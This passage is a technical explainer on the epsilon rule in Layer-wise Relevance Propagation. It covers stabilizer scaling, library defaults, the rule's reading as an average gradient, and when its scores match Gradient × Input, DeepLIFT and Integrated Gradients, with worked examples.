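A larger ε limits extreme messages and can remove noise, but it leaves more of the output unexplained and can discard real evidence against a class. Bach and colleagues preferred to keep the relevance for their digit classifiers. They observed that stabilizers made it leak, especially when explaining a class other than the digit's own. A likely reason is that the logits of other classes can be close to zero. For example, with ε = 0.5, an output neuron with a logit of 0.1 passes on only a sixth of its relevance.

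### Fixed or scaled

The effect of a fixed ε varies between layers with the size of their pre-activations. If a layer's pre-activations are around 50, ε = 0.5 absorbs about 1% of the relevance, but if they are around 0.5, it absorbs half. An alternative is to set ε to a fraction of the typical size of each layer's pre-activations, usually their root mean square.

Code in the GitHub thread *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps* does this with a factor of 0.25. In the running example, this would give ε = 0.56 in the hidden layer and 0.5 at the output, close to the values used above, so it is a strong setting and much more than a numerical safeguard. The code also adds the scaled term without the sign of z_j, which is risky in ResNet50 because some layers of this deep image network pass on negative values.

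A developer started the thread after finding heatmaps with nearly all the relevance in a few spots and tracing them to near-zero denominators. The small ε in the software was not enough to prevent the problem. Other contributors mostly blamed a different rule, which gives extra weight to positive connections and can push a negative denominator towards zero. A maintainer concluded that no single fix would work for every case.

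Zennit, the PyTorch library discussed in the thread, offers both scaling by the root mean square and clipping, which raises |z_j| to ε if it is smaller than ε and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Clipping seems better when the only aim is stability. With a threshold of 0.5, the messages of 500 and −499 become 10 and −9.98, about the same as under the epsilon rule. But the running example keeps its LRP-0 scores of 0 and 2, because none of its pre-activations is below the threshold.

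### What software does by default

Most defaults are too small to have much effect on a heatmap. Zennit and Julia-XAI both use ε = 10⁻⁶. Zennit adds it with the sign of each pre-activation, though according to its documentation, people sometimes choose larger values for purposes other than stability. In the running example, a default of 10⁻⁶ would absorb about a millionth of a unit of relevance. It prevents division by zero but not large messages, so the neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.99 would still have messages of about 499.95 and −498.95.

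Koenen and Wright's R package, innsight, sets epsilon to 0.01 in the epsilon rule, according to its source file *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*. However, it applies LRP-0 unless the user selects another rule. Captum, another PyTorch library, applies the epsilon rule by default to linear, convolutional, pooling and batch-normalisation layers.

Zennit includes biases in the denominator unless the user sets them to zero, and Julia-XAI's formula also includes them. In the GitHub thread, the maintainer noted that VGG, an older image network, needs a larger ε when the biases are left out. This is expected because, without biases, a neuron can be strongly active while its denominator is close to zero.

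Captum can return a "convergence delta", the output minus the sum of the input scores, which makes missing relevance easy to check. Its documentation attributes a nonzero delta to ε, but biases can cause one too. The documentation also says that the scores sum to one, but the published code multiplies them by the output before returning them. Comparing heatmaps from different libraries therefore requires checking the scale of the scores as well as ε.

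### A test on the Lorenz-63 system

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a much larger value, ε = 0.1, at every layer. They had submitted the study to a journal, but it had not yet been peer reviewed. They studied the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that describe a simple chaotic flow and that weather researchers often use as a test case. A ReLU network with three hidden layers learned to predict the system's three variables a short time ahead almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999).

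Because the equations are known, the researchers could compute how each variable affects the later state. They multiplied these true sensitivities by the variables' current values to get a physical counterpart to Gradient × Input and LRP. Both methods came close to this reference. Across the methods compared with this kind of reference, the signs agreed in at least 90% of the cases counted. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 or higher, except for one LRP variant that ignores negative contributions.

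In Higgs and colleagues' study, LRP-ε scores had a correlation of 0.95 with Gradient × Input scores. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 with biases in the denominator gives the same scores as Gradient × Input. The study's printed formula includes the biases, so the difference should come from ε. Higgs and colleagues say that their relatively large ε damps neurons with small pre-activations and gives a smoother redistribution. This fits the formula, but they tried only one value of ε, so their experiment does not show how the scores change with it. Their printed formula also adds ε without giving it the sign of the pre-activation. If their code did the same, it would divide by nearly zero whenever the network predicted a value close to −0.1.

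They also found that accurate predictions did not guarantee accurate explanations. The system's path forms two lobes. The network's forecasts were worst in the unstable region between them, but explanations from six of the seven methods matched the physical reference best there. Inside the lobes, where errors grow slowly, a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong sensitivities.

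## In what sense does the epsilon rule replace gradients with average gradients?

LRP-0 and LRP-ε use no derivatives, but ordinary backpropagation can compute their scores with one change. Backpropagation multiplies by an activation function's local gradient σ'(z), whereas LRP-0 in effect multiplies by the ratio σ(z)/z. If the activation function is zero at zero, as ReLU and tanh are, this ratio is the average gradient between 0 and z. Ancona and colleagues proved that this substitution gives the LRP scores and pointed out the link to average gradients.

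### The chain rule as a sum over paths

A small change in a_i changes the pre-activation z_j by w_ij times as much. The activation function then multiplies the change by its slope at z_j, so

∂a_j/∂a_i = w_ij · σ'(z_j)

Backpropagation multiplies these factors along each path from an input to the output, then adds up the paths:

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_paths (product of the weights) · (product of the local gradients σ'(z))

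In the running network, x_1 reaches the output through h_1 with weights 1 and 1, and through h_2 with weights 1 and −1. The hidden pre-activations are 3 and 1, so the output's derivative with respect to x_1 is σ'(3) − σ'(1). For x_2, both weights on the path through h_2 are −1, so the derivative is σ'(3) + σ'(1).

Ancona and colleagues keep the paths and weights but put another function g in place of σ':

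∂^g f/∂x_i = Σ_paths (product of the weights) · (product of the values g(z))

If g = σ', this is the ordinary derivative. Any other g gives a modified derivative, which also takes a single backward pass to compute. The definition covers fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and pooling layers, but excludes units that multiply two activations, such as the gates in some recurrent networks.

### Why LRP is a modified derivative

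Proposition 1 of Ancona and colleagues states that, when ε is small enough to ignore, LRP-ε gives

R_i = x_i · ∂^g f/∂x_i, with g(z) = σ(z)/z

Let D_i be the modified derivative of f with respect to the activation a_i. We can prove that R_i = a_i D_i for every neuron in every layer by induction, starting at the output and moving down one layer at a time.

The proof needs one fact about D_i. Every path from neuron i to the output starts with a connection to some neuron j in the layer above. This step contributes the factors w_ij and g(z_j), and the rest is a path from j to the output. Grouping the paths by their first step therefore gives

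D_i = Σ_j w_ij · g(z_j) · D_j

At the output neuron, the relevance and the activation are both f(x). The path from the output to itself has no factors, so D = 1 and the claim holds. (A logit has no activation function, which amounts to σ(z) = z and g = 1.)

Now suppose the claim holds for the layer that contains the neurons j. For a neuron i in the layer below:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j | LRP-0 |
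| = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · a_j D_j | The claim holds for the layer above |
| = a_i Σ_j w_ij · (σ(z_j) / z_j) · D_j | a_j = σ(z_j), and a_i is the same in every term |
| = a_i Σ_j w_ij · g(z_j) · D_j | Definition of g |
| = a_i D_i | Grouping paths by their first step |

The claim therefore also holds for the lower layer and, by induction, for all layers. At the input layer, a_i = x_i, which gives the proposition.

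The z_j in the denominator must include the bias, as in Ancona and colleagues' version of the rule. If a program omits the bias, the same steps give g = σ(z)/(z − b), where b is the neuron's bias. That ratio is generally not an average gradient, and it depends on b as well as z.

### Keeping epsilon in the formula

Ancona and colleagues drop ε in their proof, but the induction also works with it. Replacing z_j in the denominator with z_j + ε · sign(z_j) gives

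g_ε(z) = σ(z) / (z + ε · sign(z)) = (σ(z)/z) · |z| / (|z| + ε)

A neuron without a bias passes on a fraction of its relevance equal to the last factor, so LRP-ε multiplies by σ(z)/z, as LRP-0 does, and then shrinks the result. Applying the rule to the output layer as well multiplies the whole heatmap by another factor, |f(x)| / (|f(x)| + ε).

The running ReLU network with ε = 0.5 confirms the formula. The factors are 3/3.5 = 0.857 for h_1, 1/1.5 = 0.667 for h_2 and 2/2.5 = 0.8 for the output:

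R_1 = 2 · 0.8 · (0.857 − 0.667) = 0.305

R_2 = 1 · 0.8 · (0.857 + 0.667) = 1.219

These are the scores that the messages gave earlier.

For a ReLU, g_ε(z) is z/(z + ε) when z is positive and zero when it is negative. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* calls this the Attenuated Step function, because it replaces the sudden step in the ReLU's slope from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise. The paper's aim was to explain why optimising LRP-ε worked better in practice than optimising LRP-0, whose heatmaps are noisy for deep networks. The formula makes this plausible, because under LRP-0 a ReLU's factor jumps to 1 as soon as its pre-activation becomes positive, so a tiny change in the input can activate a whole set of paths. With ε, the factor starts near zero and reaches one half at z = ε.

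The phrase "average gradient" is accurate only when ε is small compared with the pre-activations. At z = 0.01, the average gradient of tanh is almost exactly 1, but with ε = 0.5 the epsilon rule replaces it with a factor of about 0.02.

### How relevance crosses the activation function

In LRP, relevance passes through an activation function unchanged. This amounts to multiplying by a slope because relevance already includes the neuron's activation, since R_j = a_j D_j. When the rule divides R_j by z_j to split it among the inputs, the result is D_j · a_j/z_j. The ratio a_j/z_j is the activation function's output divided by its input, which is the slope g(z_j).

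A tanh neuron with z = 3 has an activation of 0.995. If its outgoing weight to the output is 1, its relevance is also 0.995. This relevance passes through the tanh unchanged, and dividing it by 3 gives 0.332 per unit of contribution to z. An input that contributed 2 gets 0.663, and an input that contributed 1 gets 0.332.

A path through one hidden neuron h shows how the factors regroup. If w is the weight into h and v the weight from h to the output, LRP-0 computes the left side, and the modified derivative times the input is the right side:

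(x_i w / z_h) · (a_h v / f(x)) · f(x) = x_i · w · (a_h / z_h) · v

On the left, the linear layers divide relevance and the activation function passes it back unchanged. On the right, the linear layers multiply by their weights as usual, and the activation function contributes a_h/z_h. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan use the left grouping in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025). They write LRP as a product of one matrix per layer, as in backpropagation, but each entry is an attribution from one neuron to another instead of a partial derivative. They treat all activation functions as the identity in the backward pass, including those that are not piecewise linear, and report that this also works in practice for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

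### When the ratio is an average

The fundamental theorem of calculus gives the mean of σ' between 0 and z:

(1/z) ∫₀ᶻ σ'(t) dt = (σ(z) − σ(0)) / z

This equals σ(z)/z exactly when σ(0) = 0. The formula also holds for negative z and for ReLU, whose slope is undefined at only one point.

On a graph of σ, the local gradient is the slope of the tangent at z, and the ratio σ(z)/z is the slope of the line from the origin to (z, σ(z)). If σ(0) = 0, this line connects two points on the curve, so its slope is the curve's average slope between them. Otherwise the origin isn't on the curve, and the ratio differs from the average slope between 0 and z.

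The condition also keeps the ratio bounded near z = 0, where Ancona and colleagues note that it approaches σ'(0) even without a stabilizer. For tanh, the ratio never exceeds 1, so messages do not explode when contributions to a tanh neuron nearly cancel, just as they do not at a ReLU.

If σ(0) is not zero, rearranging the formula gives

σ(z)/z = average gradient + σ(0)/z

The extra term has nothing to do with any slope of the activation function, and it grows without limit as z approaches zero.

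### The running network with tanh

Replacing the two ReLUs with tanh shows the difference between the gradient and the average gradient. The inputs are still 2 and 1, with the same weights.

| Hidden neuron | z | Activation | Local gradient | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 3 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.332 |
| h_2 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.762 |

The output is 0.995 − 0.762 = 0.233. The path formula gives x_1 a score of 2 · (g(3) − g(1)) and x_2 a score of g(3) + g(1). LRP-0 uses the average gradients for g and Gradient × Input uses the local ones:

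| Method | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −0.860 | 1.093 | 0.233 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.820 | 0.430 | −0.390 |

The LRP-0 scores add up to the output. The Gradient × Input scores miss it by 0.624, and their sum has the wrong sign.

Most of this gap comes from h_1, which is saturated because its pre-activation lies on the flat part of the tanh curve. Raising the pre-activation from 3 to 4 would increase the activation by only 0.004. The local gradient of 0.010 correctly reflects this low sensitivity, but h_1 still supplies the larger of the two terms in the output. A hidden neuron adds g(z) · z times its outgoing weight to the sum of the two input scores. With the average gradient, g(z) · z equals the neuron's activation, so h_1 adds 0.995, compared with only 0.030 with the local gradient.

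Gradient × Input therefore understates h_1 by 0.965 and h_2 by 0.342. Because h_2 is subtracted from the output, the second error partly offsets the first, leaving the gap of 0.624.

In this example, the average gradient gives the LRP-0 scores the correct total (conservation), but it does not make the individual scores more accurate in every sense. Setting x_1 to zero raises the output to 1.523, so its leave-one-out score is −1.290. Setting x_2 to zero makes both hidden neurons equal and the output zero, so its leave-one-out score is 0.233. LRP-0 and Gradient × Input are about equally far from the leave-one-out score for x_1, but Gradient × Input is much closer for x_2. Ancona and colleagues observed something similar in a tanh network trained on MNIST, where Gradient × Input matched the effect of removing single features better than the other gradient-based methods did.

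### How activation functions compare

The next table compares the ratio that LRP-0 uses with the local gradient and the true average gradient. GELU is z · Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. SiLU is z times the logistic sigmoid of z, and softplus is ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth curve that stays above zero.

| Activation function | z | Local gradient | σ(z)/z | Average gradient |
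|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh | 3 | 0.010 | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| GELU | −1 | −0.083 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| SiLU | −2 | −0.091 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.250 | 50.2 | 0.250 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 0.502 | 69.8 | 0.501 |

For a ReLU, the local and average gradients are equal on both sides of zero, which is why LRP-0 matches Gradient × Input in a ReLU network. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) states this result for all piecewise-linear activation functions, but it holds only if each piece also lies on a line through the origin. For example, hard tanh, which clips z to between −1 and 1, is piecewise linear, but at z = 3 its local gradient is 0 and its average gradient is 1/3.

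GELU and SiLU are not monotonic. As z falls below zero, GELU drops to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and then rises back towards zero. At z = −1, a small increase in z therefore lowers the activation, so the local gradient is negative. But the activation is lower at −1 than at 0, so the average gradient over that range is positive, and the two methods give opposite signs to the same path.

For GELU, σ(z)/z is Φ(z), which lies between 0 and 1, whereas the local gradient ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. LRP-0 therefore treats GELU as a gate that lets through a fraction Φ(z) of z. For SiLU, the fraction is the logistic sigmoid of z. This is a natural description of both functions, but it ignores how the fraction changes with z.

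The average-gradient interpretation fails for the sigmoid because the sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01, the ratio of output to input is about 50, but the average gradient is about 0.25. At z = −0.01, the ratio is about −50, even though the sigmoid increases everywhere. A tiny change in the input can therefore reverse the sign of a large score. The ratio has the wrong sign at every negative pre-activation, for the same reason that starting LRP from a probability reverses the scores when the logit is negative.

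For a sigmoid, only ε limits the ratio, which can reach roughly 0.5/ε, or 500,000 at the common default of 10⁻⁶. Ancona and colleagues suspect that this explains why their LRP heatmaps for sigmoid and softplus networks concentrated on a few features. The ratio can grow this large because σ(0) is 0.5 rather than 0, not because of the curve's shape. Subtracting 0.5 from each sigmoid's output and adjusting the next layer's biases to compensate would make the ratio an average gradient again without changing the network's predictions.

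### What the average covers

The average is taken separately at each neuron. LRP-0 multiplies these averages along a path, but Ancona and colleagues caution that the chain rule does not generally hold for average gradients, so the product need not equal the gradient of the whole network averaged over a range of inputs.

Each average also starts at a pre-activation of zero, which is different from an input of zero when a neuron has a bias. Take a tanh neuron with a bias of 2 and one input that contributes 1, so that z = 3. The input raises the pre-activation from 2 to 3 and the output from 0.964 to 0.995, an increase of 0.031. But LRP-0 gives the input a third of the activation, or 0.332, because it averages the slope from 0 to 3 rather than from 2 to 3. The curve is steepest in the range covered by the bias, so LRP-0 credits the input with part of the increase due to the bias.

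Higgs and colleagues describe LRP-ε as sharing an "implicit zero reference" with Gradient × Input. For LRP, this description fits best when the network has no biases and σ(0) = 0, because an all-zero input then gives every neuron a pre-activation of zero.

### Overriding the backward pass

The proposition makes LRP easy to implement. For every operation, libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch have a backward function, which receives the derivative from the layer above and returns the derivative for the operation's input. An activation function's backward function normally multiplies by σ'(z). Ancona and colleagues published a short listing for TensorFlow that replaces it with one that computes

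incoming derivative · output / (input + eps)

The user then computes the gradient as usual and multiplies it by the input. The forward pass stays the same, so the predictions don't change.

The listing adds eps without multiplying it by the sign of the input, although the paper's formula includes the sign. The omission is mostly harmless for ReLUs but can matter a great deal for tanh. With eps = 0.01 and z = −0.009, the listing gives a factor of −9, while the signed version gives 0.47 and the average gradient is almost 1.

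The override also skips the output layer, since a logit has no activation function. In the running ReLU network with ε = 0.5, the override would give scores of 0.381 and 1.524 instead of 0.305 and 1.219. All scores grow by the same factor, which changes their sum but not their ranking.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, get the same effect by rewriting the activation function as

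z · [σ(z)/z]

and telling PyTorch to treat the bracket as a constant. The value is still σ(z), but the derivative with respect to z is now the bracket. Their proof that this reproduces LRP takes one line. If D is the derivative from above, then Gradient × Input on the lower side of the activation function gives z · [σ(z)/z] · D = σ(z) · D, which is the relevance on the upper side. Relevance has crossed unchanged.

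Arras and colleagues consider it an advantage that the linear layers then need no division and therefore no ε. They regard the value of ε as somewhat arbitrary, and it can dampen the scores. Removing ε is an advantage if it only serves to prevent division by zero. But the resulting scores are those of LRP-0, so anyone who wants the smoothing effect of a larger ε has to put it back into the bracket.

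The bracket is undefined at z = 0. Arras and colleagues suggest setting the gradient to zero there, because a neuron with zero activation has no relevance to pass on. This is consistent with how LRP distributes relevance, but it makes the messages jump at z = 0. If a GELU neuron has contributions of 5 and −4.999, the bracket is about 0.5 and the messages are about 2.5 and −2.5 times D, but if the contributions cancel exactly, both messages are zero.

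GELU and SiLU need no division. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, hold Φ(z) constant, which gives 0.5 at z = 0 without a special case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, do the same with the sigmoid factor in SiLU by overwriting the backward pass. They describe the result as a replacement model in which linear approximations take the place of the nonlinear parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same description and stresses that the forward pass is identical to the original model's.

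Not every recent method makes this substitution. According to a comparison in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), GIM changes the backward pass in several other parts of a language model but keeps the local gradient of GELU and SiLU.

Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes an implementation that propagates relevance instead of a derivative. Hooks temporarily overwrite the gradient computation of chosen layers. The Epsilon rule divides relevance at a linear layer, and the Pass rule returns what it receives unchanged, which is correct for an activation function when what it receives is relevance. If a program already divides relevance at the linear layers, also multiplying by σ(z)/z at the activation functions would be a mistake, because it would apply the ratio twice.

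RelP uses the modified derivative to estimate how the output would change if a component's activation came from another input, and the average-gradient reading is less secure for this purpose. RelP multiplies the difference between the two activations by the modified derivative, but the average is still taken from 0 to z, not between the two values. Suppose the swap moves a GELU neuron's pre-activation from −1 to −3. The neuron's activation rises by 0.155. Using the local gradient gives an estimated rise of 0.167, while using the average gradient gives an estimated fall of 0.317. This is a single neuron chosen to show the problem, and RelP also changes how other parts of the network pass gradients back, so the example does not establish how well the method works overall.

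## When does LRP-ε agree with Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients?

LRP-0 uses an average gradient at each neuron, whereas backpropagation uses the local gradient. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also use average gradients, but they average over different ranges. In some networks these differences disappear and the methods produce the same heatmap. The comparisons below assume that ε is small enough to ignore, which reduces LRP-ε to LRP-0, and that the denominator includes biases.

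### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients. The user picks a baseline x̄. The method moves the input in a straight line from x̄ to x and averages the gradient of the whole network along the way:

R_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered. The scores are complete because integrating the slope along a path gives the total change in the output. A program approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, whereas LRP needs a single backward pass.

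Integrated Gradients assumes that the features change together, along a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. The Shapley value, an alternative from game theory, switches them one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. If the output is the smaller of x_1 and x_2, the input is (1, 3), and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x_1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

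### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes, works backward through the layers as LRP does. But it first runs the network on the baseline as well as the input, so that each neuron has a reference pre-activation z̄ next to its actual pre-activation z. The Rescale rule then replaces the local gradient of each activation function with

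(σ(z) − σ(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

This is the average gradient between z̄ and z for any activation function, even if σ(0) ≠ 0. The rest of the calculation uses the modified derivative from the previous section but multiplies it by x_i − x̄_i instead of x_i. When z is close to z̄, DeepLIFT can use the local gradient instead, so it doesn't need an ε.

A bias adds the same amount to z and z̄, so it cancels in the difference. DeepLIFT therefore assigns no relevance to biases, and its scores are complete as long as the network only adds up activations and applies activation functions to the sums.

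DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can disagree when a network multiplies activations. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x_1 − 1) · ReLU(x_2). At (2, 1), with a zero baseline, their formula for DeepLIFT gives scores of 1 and 1, which add up to 2 although the output rises only from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to the change in output.

### The conditions for exact agreement

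Ancona and colleagues proved the results in the first two rows of this table and the linear case in the last row. The other results follow from the short arguments below.

| LRP-0 gives the same scores as | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | All activation functions are ReLUs |
| DeepLIFT with a zero baseline | No biases, and σ(0) = 0 |
| Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | No biases, σ(0) = 0, and one hidden layer |
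| All three | The model is linear, or it is a ReLU network without biases |

The second row holds because an all-zero input gives every neuron a pre-activation of zero if the network has no biases and σ(0) = 0. The Rescale ratio then becomes σ(z)/z, which is the ratio in LRP-0.

In a ReLU network of any depth without biases, multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies every pre-activation by α. No ReLU switches on or off along the straight path from zero to the input, so the gradient is constant along that path. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline averages this constant gradient and therefore gives the same result as Gradient × Input.

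Most real ReLU networks have biases. In these networks, LRP-0 still matches Gradient × Input but generally not DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients. Koenen and Wright's summary of the result is too broad because it omits the condition on biases. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is a counterexample. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the hidden ReLU is inactive, so LRP-0 and Gradient × Input both give x a score of 0, and LRP-0 attributes the whole output of 1 to the output bias. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give x a score of 1.

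Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to show that gradients can miss a feature that changed the output. LRP-0 has the same problem in a ReLU network, because its scores there equal the Gradient × Input scores. Their claim that LRP avoids the problem by using a baseline therefore can't be right for LRP-0 in such a network.

### The zero reference in LRP

We can write the ratio in LRP-0 as (σ(z) − 0)/(z − 0), which is the Rescale rule's ratio with every neuron's reference pre-activation and reference activation set to zero. In a network with biases, there may be no input that makes all these values zero. DeepLIFT's references always come from an actual run of the network.

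For the tanh neuron with a bias of 2 from the previous section, LRP-0 gave the input a relevance of 0.332. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline compares the output with its value at the reference pre-activation of 2, so it gives the input only 0.031, the change in output that the input causes.

The difference can be much larger near a threshold. For example, ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.1 at x = 10.1. LRP-0 and Gradient × Input give 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias at this point, but they give x a score of 0 at x = 9.9. DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1 at x = 10.1 and 0 at x = 9.9, so its score doesn't jump when the neuron switches on.

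DeepLIFT also lets the user choose what to compare the input with. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* suggests a reference image with a specific property, so that the scores explain the difference from that image. *ISeeU* (2019), a study of a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, mentions references based on medical knowledge or on the average of each measurement. Either is clearly better than zero for raw measurements, since a blood pressure of zero is an extreme reading, not an absence of information.

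One can partly reproduce DeepLIFT's choice of reference in LRP by shifting the data so that the chosen reference becomes zero, and adjusting the first layer's biases so that the network's predictions stay the same. But the hidden neurons still have references of zero, so the result generally differs from DeepLIFT's.

As the investment example showed, the choice of baseline can change the ranking. According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), a feature with a large score under one baseline can be irrelevant under another. Deng, Zou and colleagues point out in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) that a black baseline favours white pixels over black ones. White pixels differ from the baseline by up to 255, while black pixels don't differ at all, so a black object may get no credit.

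The coding of the data has the same effect in LRP, as the MNIST heatmaps showed. Ancona and colleagues used the same −1 to 1 coding as Bach and colleagues, so the zero baseline in their comparison was a uniform mid-grey image. They argue for zero because a network's output for a zero input is often close to zero, but they concede that the choice is arbitrary.

### Why one hidden layer is enough for agreement

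Take a network with one hidden layer, no biases and a linear output:

f(x) = Σ_j v_j σ(z_j), with z_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i

The weight v_j connects hidden neuron j to the output. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients evaluates the network at αx, where neuron j has a pre-activation of αz_j. As α goes from 0 to 1, this moves from 0 to z_j at a constant speed. The average of the slope along the path is therefore the neuron's average gradient:

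∫₀¹ σ'(αz_j) dα = (σ(z_j) − σ(0)) / z_j

Putting this into the definition gives

R_i = x_i · Σ_j w_ij · v_j · (σ(z_j) − σ(0)) / z_j

If σ(0) = 0, this is the LRP-0 score. Since tanh(0) = 0, Integrated Gradients gives the LRP-0 scores of −0.860 and 1.093 in the running tanh example.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients also agree in any network with one hidden layer, for any baseline and with or without biases. This is because each hidden pre-activation moves at a constant speed from z̄_j to z_j, and both methods average the slope over that range.

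### Two layers of tanh

With a second layer of tanh, the pre-activations no longer move at a constant speed. Consider

y = tanh(tanh(3x_1) + x_2)

at (1, 1). The inner tanh outputs 0.995, so the outer neuron has a pre-activation of 1.995 and the output is 0.964. LRP-0 divides the output in the ratio 0.995 to 1 and passes the first part on to x_1. There are no biases and tanh(0) = 0, so DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same scores.

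| Method | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 and DeepLIFT | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.964 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.623 | 0.341 | 0.964 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients are both complete, but LRP-0 assigns x_1 and x_2 almost equal relevance, while Integrated Gradients assigns x_1 nearly twice as much as x_2.

The score of x_2 is easier to follow because x_2 passes through only the outer tanh. Both methods average the slope of that tanh as its pre-activation goes from 0 to 1.995. LRP-0 averages uniformly over the pre-activation and gets 0.483. Integrated Gradients averages uniformly over α and gets a lower value, 0.341. At α = 0.5, the inner tanh has already reached 0.905 and the outer pre-activation is 1.405, so the whole second half of the path falls on the flat part of the outer tanh.

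For x_1, Integrated Gradients averages the product of the outer and inner slopes along the path. Both slopes are large near the start and small near the end, so their product averages 0.623, while the product of their separate averages is only 0.341 × 0.995 = 0.339. Average gradients therefore do not obey the chain rule. LRP-0 also multiplies separate averages, but it takes the outer one over the pre-activation, which gives 0.483 × 0.995 = 0.481.

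Sundararajan and colleagues state the failure as an inequality between ratios of differences, but if the quantities are single numbers, the factors cancel and the two sides are equal. In a network like this one with only one input feature, LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients would both give that feature the whole output. The two methods' scores can differ only if at least two inputs reach a neuron at different rates.

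The example doesn't show which answer is better. The Shapley values, 0.481 and 0.483, match the LRP-0 scores to three decimals because the two contributions to the outer neuron are almost equal in size. Integrated Gradients gives x_1 the larger score because x_1's effect comes early on a path where both inputs grow together, and the function doesn't determine that choice of path.

In practice the gap may often be small. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT closely approximated Integrated Gradients on most of their image and text tasks, especially with simple models. The exception was a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations. Their finding applies to LRP-0 only where LRP-0 matches DeepLIFT.

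### Who gets the credit for interactions

Deng and colleagues compare the methods by expanding the network's output as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the features. A term such as x_1² belongs to one feature, but the methods differ in how they divide an interaction term such as x_1²x_2 between its features. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, so x_1 gets 2/3 and x_2 gets 1/3, while the Shapley value gives each feature half.

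LRP-ε attributions in ReLU networks can include interactions between features, so Deng and colleagues' label for the method, "without interaction", is misleading. They chose it because they find only the first-order term, x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, but they expand the function around the input x, where the gradient already includes interactions as measured from a zero baseline. In the earlier example, ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) at (1, 1), the whole output of 1 is an interaction, because either feature alone gives 0. LRP-0 and Gradient × Input assign 1 to each feature, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients assign 1/2 to each.

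The point of expansion also changes the conclusions about other methods. The 2021 paper reports that the leave-one-out score contains no interactions. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) expands around the baseline instead, and finds that the score assigns every interaction in full to each feature involved.

ReLU networks also lack the higher derivatives that a Taylor series needs. Both papers suggest studying softplus networks instead to gain insight into ReLU networks. For studying LRP-ε, however, softplus networks are a poor substitute, because the average-gradient interpretation fails for softplus.

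In *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) objected that LRP-ε and DeepLIFT give each input a proportional share of all the higher-order terms, including those that belong to other inputs. The 2021 paper instead concludes that DeepLIFT divides terms by their exponents at each layer, as Integrated Gradients does. For a single neuron, the two descriptions give the same numbers. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a pre-activation of 4, and the series for the activation function contains z². Then z² is 16, made up of 9 from the first input alone, 1 from the second alone and 6 from their interaction. A proportional share gives the first input 3/4 of 16, or 12, which is its own 9 plus half the interaction. The second gets 4, which is its own 1 plus the other half. So the 2020 objection fails for DeepLIFT at a single neuron, and also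 for LRP-0 if the neuron has no bias and σ(0) = 0.

In deeper networks, LRP-0 and DeepLIFT use the exponents of each neuron's direct inputs, not those of the original features. In the two-layer example, write h for the output of the inner tanh. The series for the outer tanh contains the term −h²x_2, and LRP-0 gives 2/3 of it to h and so to x_1. But h is itself a series in x_1, so h²x_2 contains a term in x_1⁴x_2. Integrated Gradients gives x_1 4/5 of that term, and LRP-0 still gives it 2/3. (The series in x_1 doesn't converge at x_1 = 1, so it illustrates the rule but can't reproduce the scores in the table.)

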